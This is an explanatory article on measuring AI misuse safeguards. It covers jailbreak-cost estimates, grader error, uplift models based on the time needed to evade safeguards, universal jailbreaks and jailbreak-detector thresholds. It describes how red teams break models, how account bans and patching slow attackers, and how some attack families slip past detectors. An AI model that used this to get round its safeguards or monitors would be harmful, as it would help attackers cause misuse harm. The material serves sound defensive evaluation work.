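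The bound also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. Under the formula, twice as many failed attacks would double the bound even if the safeguards stayed the same. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. That figure can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, but this compares a simple average for Grok with a bound from the elaborate formula. For cyber on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24 and the formula gives $206, because the formula includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable and corrects for near-duplicates. When the formula is used for every model, the bound for the two strong models is about 70 to 140 times the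 cost for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and the ranking stays the same. The announcement also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked across every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one domain and found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they don't account for the attacker getting caught. Wang and colleagues point out that real attackers face limits on their requests and may lose their accounts. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly criticizes current evaluations for mostly ignoring access controls and monitoring after launch. The $58 figure may be far too low if the developer suspends accounts quickly, but an expert attacker could probably spend less if it doesn't.

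### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

FAR.AI had too many attempts, hundreds of thousands, for people to read every answer, so it automated the grading. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed on all three. To check the grader, the red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

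These two rates make it possible to estimate the true success rate from the observed one. The grader catches 76.4% of real successes and adds 2.3% of the failures, so

observed rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023)

If the grader reports a 40% success rate, the true rate is 0.377 / 0.741, or about 51%. If 510 of 1,000 attempts really succeeded, the grader would correctly flag about 390 of them and wrongly flag about 11 of the 490 failures, for a total of 401, which matches the reported 40%.

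FAR.AI requires a measured success rate of 75% for a universal jailbreak, which the formula converts to a true rate of about 98%. An attack with a true rate of 85% would reach the required 54 measured successes out of 72 only about one time in 20. If the formula is right, FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

But the formula holds only if the grader makes errors at the same rate everywhere, and in the hand-labeled answers its error rate differed by domain. The grader missed 33.3% of real successes in biology and 11.4% in cyber, and made no false alarms in either. An observed 40% would therefore mean a true rate of about 60% in biology and 45% in cyber. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such differences can distort a comparison between models. In their example, attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader grades about 80% of the answers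 from each correctly. Yet one system appears to have an attack success rate of 46% and the other 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Grader errors can also differ between attack methods, since some methods produce confused answers that graders mistake for successes.

The way FAR.AI chose the 600 answers is a bigger problem for the formula. All the real successes came from 400 answers by Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team had selected so that the grader had flagged about half of them as successes. Of the 194 flagged answers, 188 were real successes, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. Suppose the grader had flagged only 10% of all the attempts from which the team drew this sample. At the same proportions, the true rate would be 0.10 × 188/194 + 0.90 × 58/206, or about 35%, and the grader would have missed 72% of the real successes. The formula, which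 uses a miss rate of 23.6%, would have given a true rate of about 10%. To use the formula safely, a developer needs error rates from a random sample of the answers whose success rate it wants to correct.

There is hardly any evidence on how often the grader misses real successes for the strongest models. FAR.AI hand-labelled 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second look, found no real successes among them, so the miss rate can't be calculated for these two models. The hand-labelled set didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

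People also make mistakes. FAR.AI's staff rechecked the 84 answers on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and reversed 18 of the original labels. This lowered the share of missed successes from 28.5% to 23.6%. But they rechecked only disagreements, so they couldn't find cases where the grader and the labeller had made the same mistake. The labellers were red-teamers rather than chemists or biologists, and FAR.AI didn't test whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

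A developer can choose which kind of mistake its grader makes more often. MLCommons tunes its graders to avoid calling a harmful answer safe, which raises the observed attack success rate. FAR.AI's three-part rule lowers it. A 40% success rate from one organisation therefore isn't equivalent to a 40% success rate from the other.

False alarms are the bigger worry for the debt-advice company because it expects few attempts to succeed. A grader that wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts would flag four or five of 200 against a perfect assistant, and that assistant would fail the company's rule nearly half the time. The formula doesn't help at such low rates, since it turns an observed rate of 2% into a true rate below zero. With only 200 answers, though, staff can read them all.

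### Intervals, zero successes and attempts that resemble one another

Even with perfect grading, another 1,000 random attacks would give somewhat different counts. A confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For Grok 4.5, 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks give a 95% interval of 5.0% to 8.0%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 in 1,000 give 1.1% to 2.8%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For a release rule, the company mostly cares about the upper end of the interval. Four successes in 200 attempts give an upper limit of about 4.5% at 95% confidence, which just meets the company's 5% requirement.

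The true success rate can be above zero even when every attempt fails. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 0.3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit. Zero successes in the company's 200 attempts would put it at 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

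FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a limit of 0.3% could still leave 300,000 working attacks. The limit also holds only if the screening and the grader would have recognised a universal jailbreak in the sample. It applies to attacks drawn at random, whereas a real attacker can choose which ones to try, and a later section covers that case.

The zero-success calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. FAR.AI drew its random attacks separately from one large pool, so the calculation is reasonable for the share of attacks in that pool that work. It is much less reasonable for the 500 expert attacks, which reflect one person's habits. If that red-teamer had overlooked a whole approach, they would probably have overlooked it in another 500 attacks too.

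Most red teams have this problem because they reuse their methods. Suppose the company's testers make their 200 attempts by trying ten methods on 20 requests each. If a method fails on the first few requests, it will probably fail on the others, so the later attempts add little information. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per method and ρ is the correlation between attempts that share a method. With m = 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. Even with zero successes, the true success rate could then be up to about 15%, ten times the limit for independent attempts. Reusing requests has a similar effect. Trying fifty methods on the same four requests would test those four thoroughly but reveal little about anything else a visitor might ask.

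FAR.AI's cost formula corrects for this based on how many building blocks two attacks share. If ten equally good attacks all overlapped with each other by half, they would count as fewer than two distinct attacks, and the estimated cost of finding one would rise by a factor of 5.5. But the correction applies only to attacks that work, so it can't show how many of the 1,000 failed attacks on Fable 5 were near-duplicates.

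The debt-advice company can avoid much of the problem by planning for its testers to try, for example, 100 methods on two different requests each. With the same correlation, the 200 attempts would provide as much information as about 133 independent ones, and zero successes would be consistent with a success rate of up to 2.2%.

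## Estimating risk from the effort needed to evade safeguards

The debt-advice company can set its limit as a share of attempts because a single usable phishing email already does harm. Large-scale harm usually takes weeks of work and many answers from the assistant, so a developer also needs to know whether its safeguards would take so long to evade that attackers would give up. Davies's team took more than seven hours to break one model, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many attackers would have stopped trying.

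*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI summarised, shows how to estimate risk from the effort needed to evade safeguards. In its example, a hypothetical developer has an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that releasing the assistant with safeguards adds less expected harm than a stated limit.

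### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer them. They can word the requests however they like and use anything a real attacker could find or buy, including jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-team member, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

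Clymer and colleagues designed the test so that any error would tend to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. For example, testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Contractors earn a bonus for beating the safeguards, and none of them own shares in the developer. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test.

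Account bans are tested separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try. If a tester spends 17 days getting 60 requests answered and triggers three bans, and a new account takes two days to obtain, evading the safeguards takes 17 + 3 × 2 = 23 days.

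The test also needs to account for fast patching. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. Experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so a real attacker might get only three answers from a jailbreak before it stops working. A tester could use the same jailbreak to complete the entire set of requests in an afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

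Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves into a distribution of evasion times and extrapolates it beyond the length of the test.

### The uplift model

The next step is to convert evasion time into expected harm with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Uplift is the expected harm if the developer releases the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm if the developer doesn't.

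| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | Probability density of the time t that attackers are willing to spend | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
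| Q | Harmful requests per day that an attacker makes to the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E |

The formulas for annual risk and uplift are:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

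R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

Each integral covers all lengths of time from zero upwards and averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. In at least one text version of the paper, the first formula has p_pre, which looks like a slip because p_none fits the definitions.

The red team's result comes in through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

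An attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests to the unguarded assistant. The only effect of safeguards is to add E(r) days to the time the same attacker needs to reach the same chance of success.

### From evasion time to risk and back

Suppose 100 people a year start an attempt, and only those who complete the work can succeed, each with a 10% chance. The time people are willing to keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30). The work takes 60 days without the assistant and 20 days with the unguarded assistant, at three requests a day. The safeguards add the 23 days from the red-team example. All these numbers are invented, and setting D to 1 makes the result a number of successful attacks.

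| | Days to complete | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 13.5% | 1.35 | |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 51.3% | 5.13 | 3.78 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 43 | 23.9% | 2.39 | 1.03 |

The safeguards cut the uplift by 73%. They don't remove it, because nearly a quarter of the attackers are willing to spend 43 days.

The developer can also work backwards to find how strong its controls must be. If it will accept an uplift of at most 1.5, total successes can't exceed 1.35 + 1.5 = 2.85 a year, so at most 28.5% of attackers may persist to the end. Solving e^(−t/30) = 0.285 gives t = 37.6 days. The work takes 20 days without safeguards, so evasion must take at least another 17.6 days.

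That requirement can guide the settings of particular controls. Without bans, the tester's 17 days would give an uplift of 1.56, slightly too high. The safeguards pass only because new accounts take a long time to get. If the second team found a way to open an account in an hour, the developer would have to strengthen its identity checks, ban users sooner or improve the detector.

Patching can matter even more. If one jailbreak that takes seven hours to find keeps working, the attacker loses less than a day, and the uplift is still about 3.6. If the developer patches each jailbreak within a day and the attacker must spend another seven hours on each of the 20 days, the total is 140 hours, or 17.5 eight-hour days, which almost meets the requirement. This calculation optimistically assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak and that the next one is always as hard to find. But the seven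 hours were an expert's, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Similar times are still realistic for experts. Davies's team recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

### When the persistence estimate is wrong

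The estimate of how long attackers will persist is probably the hardest to check, because attackers are difficult to survey. The table shows how the results change if the mean persistence time is not 30 days.

| Mean persistence | Expected successes with safeguards | Uplift with 23 days of evasion | Evasion needed to hold uplift at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.57 | 0.39 | 6.7 days |
| 30 days | 2.39 | 1.03 | 17.6 days |
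| 60 days | 4.88 | 1.20 | 19.5 days |
| 120 days | 6.99 | 0.92 | 13.5 days |

A developer that underestimates attackers' persistence may set its safeguard target too low. If it assumed a mean of 15 days, it would aim for 6.7 days of evasion, and if the true mean were 30, the uplift would be about 2.7, nearly twice the limit. The uplift peaks at a mean of about 50 days, because very patient attackers would mostly finish the work without the assistant. In this example, 20 days of evasion keeps the uplift below 1.5 whatever the mean is.

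The exponential shape is an assumption too, and errors in it can matter more than errors in the mean. If every attacker persisted for exactly 40 days, none would finish the 43 days of work, and the uplift would be zero. If they all persisted for 50 days, everyone would finish with the assistant and no one without it, for an uplift of 10.

Variation in evasion time has a similar effect, so the developer shouldn't just average the red team's curves. If 40% of attackers can evade the safeguards in half a day and 60% need 38 days, the average is still 23 days. But the uplift rises from 1.03 to 1.53, because the quick attackers add more successes than the slow ones take away. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the whole distribution.

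### Responding to a sudden universal jailbreak

After release, many more people can look for jailbreaks, and one of them may publish a universal jailbreak that lets anyone evade the safeguards in almost no time. Testing before launch can't rule this out. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

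The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies:

- It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
- It continues the safeguard evaluation for as long as the assistant is available, giving testers months to search and letting them look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. A public bounty programme can be part of this.
- If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, it corrects the deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access.

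Security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. This programme could supply some of the evidence for the second policy.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure. A program gives attempts random start dates and picks a day on which a universal jailbreak appears. Attackers progress at the safeguarded rate until that day, then continue from where they are at the unguarded rate. Someone halfway through the 43-day attempt above would then need only 10 more days instead of 21.5. Averaging many runs gives the annualised risk over time.

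With the paper's example parameters, the risk starts to climb soon after the jailbreak and crosses the limit three months later. A developer that responds within one month would have two months to spare. The printed pseudo-code for the simulation appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the program that produced the three-month figure does the same, it overstates the risk, which would take longer than three months to cross the limit.

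The lag depends on how long the harmful work takes. In the invented example, someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears can finish in 20 days, so a one-month response would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues call their one-month figure arbitrary and similarly warn about harms an attacker could cause within days. Each developer has to run the simulation with its own estimates and use the result to set its response time.

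The simulation also relies on three assumptions. The first is that once safeguards fail, the assistant is exactly as helpful as the unguarded version, which is suitably pessimistic. The second is that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and on which assistant is available. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts occur or when they start, which is doubtful because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried, and they might all start in the same week. The risk would then cross the limit sooner.

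A fast response is also useless if the safeguards aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. It may have added little risk, because contractors aren't anonymous members of the public. But a red team's evasion times don't apply to traffic that bypasses the safeguards it tested, so the safety case depends on a separate claim that safeguards stay in place throughout deployment.

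### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

The most important assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. In practice, it may also make an attacker more competent. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used advanced models to write a biology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. Writing a protocol is one step of many, so this figure doesn't apply to a whole attempt. But if the assistant raised the chance that a completed attempt succeeds from 10% to 20%, the uplift with the same 23 days of evasion would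 be 3.42 instead of 1.03. A developer can put the higher chance into p_pre, the curve of success against time. The safeguards would then still only delay the attacker, and anyone patient enough would get the full benefit of the assistant.

The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly, and a fixed amount of damage from each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead presents nine models of cyberattacks in which AI can change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. If the assistant's release attracted more attackers and raised attempts from 100 to 150 a year, the uplift in the example would be 2.22, well over the limit, even if the safeguards were as strong as before.

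Two other assumptions are that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant, and that they gain nothing from making more than a fixed number per day. These might hold for a patient novice working in a laboratory, but an attacker who runs automated cyberattacks could use thousands of answers a day and finish the work before the next patch. Automation also makes days of human effort a less useful measure. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead expresses jailbreak risk as a function of the attacker's computing power, which may suit such attacks better.

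Attackers can also take the refused requests elsewhere, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to break, attackers can already finish in 20 days without this developer's assistant. The baseline is then 5.13 successes, and releasing a second unguarded assistant adds nothing. Every developer could therefore use its rivals' weak safeguards to justify dropping its own. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase over what conventional tools allow, which avoids this problem. However, the result then no longer shows how much harm one developer could prevent by acting alone. A developer could calculate both figures and use the one based on conventional tools for its limit.

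The model treats attempts as independent, although attackers may share jailbreaks and learn from each other's failures. If the red team's evasion times already account for this sharing, it doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it still makes very bad years more likely, which an average can hide.

The remaining assumption, that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, excludes harms that take only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues say that their safety case is difficult to justify for such harms, and they leave open the question of harms that happen too fast for a developer to respond. The debt-advice company's phishing risk is of this kind, because a visitor could get a usable email in minutes and leave. The company's limit on the share of successful attempts suits this risk better.

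### Using an uncertain estimate

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution when a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details.

Attempts to use real numbers show how uncertain these estimates can be. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, also multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtract a baseline without AI. For cybercrime, they take the baseline from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative and say that the calculation doesn't determine release decisions. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

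If the number of attempts and the chance of success in the worked example could each be three times too high or too low, the uplift could be anywhere from 0.11 to 9.3. The central estimate of 1.03 would then be poor evidence that the uplift is below a limit of 1.5. But the safeguards would still cut the uplift by 73%, because errors in those two inputs change the guarded and unguarded figures by the same factor. The model is therefore more reliable for comparing controls, such as faster patching and stricter identity checks, than for estimating how many attacks will happen.

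The required evasion time is also less sensitive to the inputs than the risk is. If the developer takes the highest value for both inputs, the uplift is nine times as large, but the evasion time needed to hold it at 1.5 only about doubles, from 17.6 to 36.5 days. If the developer can make evasion take that long without burdening honest users too much, it doesn't need to resolve the disagreement about the inputs. Otherwise, it will have to decide how much caution is worthwhile, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

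## Setting a detector's threshold

The debt-advice company can choose its detector's threshold by capping the share of harmless requests it will block, by searching for the settings that let the fewest attacks through under that cap, or by assigning a weight to each kind of error. Whichever method it uses, the threshold will work as planned only if the data used to set it resemble the company's real traffic.

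### A false-positive budget

The simplest method starts with a false-positive budget, the share of harmless requests that the company is willing to flag. Suppose the budget is 5% and the company has 200 harmless prompts. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest, sets the threshold at the 191st, and flags anything that scores higher. This flags nine of the 200 prompts, or 4.5%. A threshold at the 190th score would flag exactly 5% of these prompts, but on average about 5.5% of new harmless prompts.

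This method sets the threshold without harmful examples, which are harder to collect than harmless ones. The company still needs some harmful examples to measure how many attacks the threshold catches.

A team can also state the budget as a number of alarms. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes detectors for intruders who probe a company's directory of users and computers. The developers chose the threshold that caught the most malicious activity while averaging fewer than one false alarm per customer per day. In one example, the chosen threshold caught 57% of the malicious cases in the validation data. Staff can plan their work around a daily number of alarms, but the threshold has to change if traffic grows.

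### The lowest attack success within the budget

With one detector and one threshold, the budget already determines the answer. Lowering the threshold can only catch more attacks, so the company should go as low as the budget allows. A search is useful when there are several settings to choose. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, combine up to five checks on biology requests, each with its own threshold. They write the goal as

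minimise JSR(λ) subject to FPR(λ) ≤ ε

where λ stands for the thresholds, JSR is the jailbreak success rate and ε is the budget. They tried three levels of strictness on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts.

| Strictness | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts let through |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| Medium | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 12 of 30 (40.0%) |
| High | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

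A developer willing to block at most 5% of harmless prompts would choose the low setting, and one willing to block up to 10% would choose the medium setting. But 30 harmless prompts are too few for this decision. Two blocked prompts out of 30 are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 22%, so the medium setting could block far more than 10%. The more combinations the developer compares, the more it needs to test the chosen one on fresh prompts.

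### A ratio of error costs

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Flagging the request costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and passing it costs p × (cost of a miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag anything with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) applies this long-established rule to document filters and treats the choice of ratio as a governance decision. That seems right, since engineers have no special knowledge of how to weigh frustrated customers against a phishing email.

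The rule works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate, and they often aren't. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and gives a new request a 90% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one live request in 10,000 is harmful, the correct odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. This is far below the 4.8% cut-off, so the company should let the request through. Kumar and Sahaym had a similar problem, because their filter's probabilities were based on an assumed share of about 34% malicious documents, while the true share in their tests ranged from 9% to 75%.

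Checking the average error of a detector's probabilities over all inputs can miss large errors on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined Prompt-Guard-2, a small detector of instructions that attackers plant in text. In one test, its probabilities were off by an average of 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over the attacks alone.

A developer can set a threshold without estimating probabilities by weighting measured error rates according to how serious each kind of error is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for Google's detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. A one-percentage-point rise in false alarms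 on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) weights errors the other way. Its safety index combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones, and gives the first rate more weight because the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. That may be sensible for ranking models, but a developer should consider how rare harmful requests are before using the same weights to set a threshold.

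### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 10,000 harmless requests. Even if it also catches all 100 harmful ones, about 99% of its flags will be wrong. If it catches 75, only about one flag in 134 will be right.

On such a service, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 requests, and ten percentage points of misses is ten attacks. Under Google's weights, one missed attack would therefore count as much as about 1,000 wrongly flagged ordinary requests.

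Whether 10,000 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged request. Automatic refusals would annoy some users, but that may be acceptable if they stop the model from helping with a biological weapon. If staff spend a minute on each flag, the service needs about 21 people reading full-time. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would leave only 100 false alarms a day, but the service would need about 10,000 harmless prompts to set that threshold, and the detector might catch very few harmful requests. Anthropic's newer classifiers for Claude, which refused 0.05% of production traffic, would refuse about 500 requests a day at this volume.

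A second, more careful check can reduce the burden. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for a detector that uses little compute. It passes requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while sending it less than 10% of the requests.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

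The company used the 191st score because of a method called conformal calibration, which gives a guarantee about false positives without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. For each new request it calculates

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of harmless calibration prompts. The detector flags the request if the p-value is no higher than the budget. With 200 prompts and a budget of 5%, this means flagging a request only if at most nine calibration scores are as high as its own, which puts the threshold at the 191st lowest score.

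The probability that the detector flags a new harmless request is guaranteed to be at most 5% if the 200 calibration prompts and the new request are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 201 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. The detector flags the request only if its score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201, or just under 5%.

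But *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that this is an average over many possible calibration sets. The company has only one set, so its true false-positive rate could be higher or lower than the average. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives a formula for the spread. If the threshold is the 191st of 200 scores, the formula implies that the true rate will be between 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of cases. With the company's 2,000 harmless requests and a budget of 1%, the range is about 0.6% to 1.5%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance is roughly α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the budget and n is the number of prompts, so using four times as many prompts roughly halves the spread. *A Gentle Introduction* says 1,000 is enough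 for most purposes.

If the company wants 95% confidence that its own threshold stays within 5%, it should use the 196th score instead, which flags four of the 200 prompts. The red team's limit of four successes in 200 attempts comes from the same calculation.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones for phishing and spam detectors. They set a false-positive limit of 1% and used 2,000 legitimate emails for the conformal calibration. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the detector, the ordinary threshold wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and the conformal one 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Claude gave only 11 different scores, which left few possible thresholds, and the conformal one was stricter. With GPT-4o, the conformal threshold caught only 56.4% of the unwanted emails, which Bista and colleagues consider too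 few for deployment. Averaging three GPT-4o runs, with some randomness in the answers, produced finer scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives.

The guarantee doesn't cover detection. It also doesn't apply to each group of users separately, so a detector could meet a 1% budget overall and still flag 10% of requests from customers who write in poor English.

It also weakens when live traffic differs from the calibration prompts. The false-positive rate can then exceed the budget by as much as the total variation distance between their distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. With a budget of 1% and a distance of 0.05, the rate could reach 6%. Developers seldom know this distance. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a detector on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on those from another, it flagged 2.1%, above the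 1% limit.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found much larger differences for jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals and a simpler one that looks for unusual text. The detectors guarded four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against 12 families of published jailbreaks. The researchers set thresholds with a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied them to real users' chatbot prompts from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

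A detector called MTK wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could easily produce a rate of 7% or 8%, but rarely one above 9%. Calibrating MTK on an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts lowered the false-positive rate, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number.

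MTK scores each request by comparing it with a bank of harmful and harmless reference examples, and the harmless ones included other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts therefore scored lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly prompts was too low and inflated the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged across attack families, but flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat prompts. After the researchers recalibrated it on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, it flagged 5.4% of ToxicChat prompts and caught 57.0% of the attacks.

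Detection was much worse than average for some attack families. For SAA, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama 2, but the recalibrated threshold caught only 11.4% of the attacks. When the realised false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection reached 100%. This can happen if every attack in a family scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks, while one that flags the top 7% catches them all.

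The jump doesn't justify a 7.6% budget for everyone, because a developer would discover it only by testing SAA, and the best setting for another family could be different. The jump also makes the reported detection rate sensitive to small calibration errors. Even with 1,000 calibration prompts, a threshold set for a 5% budget can easily have a true rate anywhere from 3.7% to 6.4%, so two careful teams could get very different results for the same detector.

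With a 1% false-alarm budget, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. The detector of unusual text caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, but its average across all attack families was only 9% to 17%. Adding it to MTK could help catch SAA attacks that MTK misses, but the combined false alarms from both detectors would have to stay within the budget.

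Another possible fix is to include examples similar to the attacks MTK misses among its reference examples. The researchers replaced 200 of its 800 harmful reference examples with ones that resembled SAA and recalibrated the threshold. The results below are averages over three reference banks, so the starting rates differ from those above.

| Model | SAA detected before | SAA detected after | Other families detected before | Other families detected after |
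|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the change fixed detection of SAA but modestly reduced detection of the other families. On Llama 2, the small drop in detection may be unrelated to SAA, because replacing the same examples with ordinary harmful ones caused a similar drop. On Mistral, detection fell for SAA and collapsed for every other family. A developer who retested only on SAA would have missed most of these drops.

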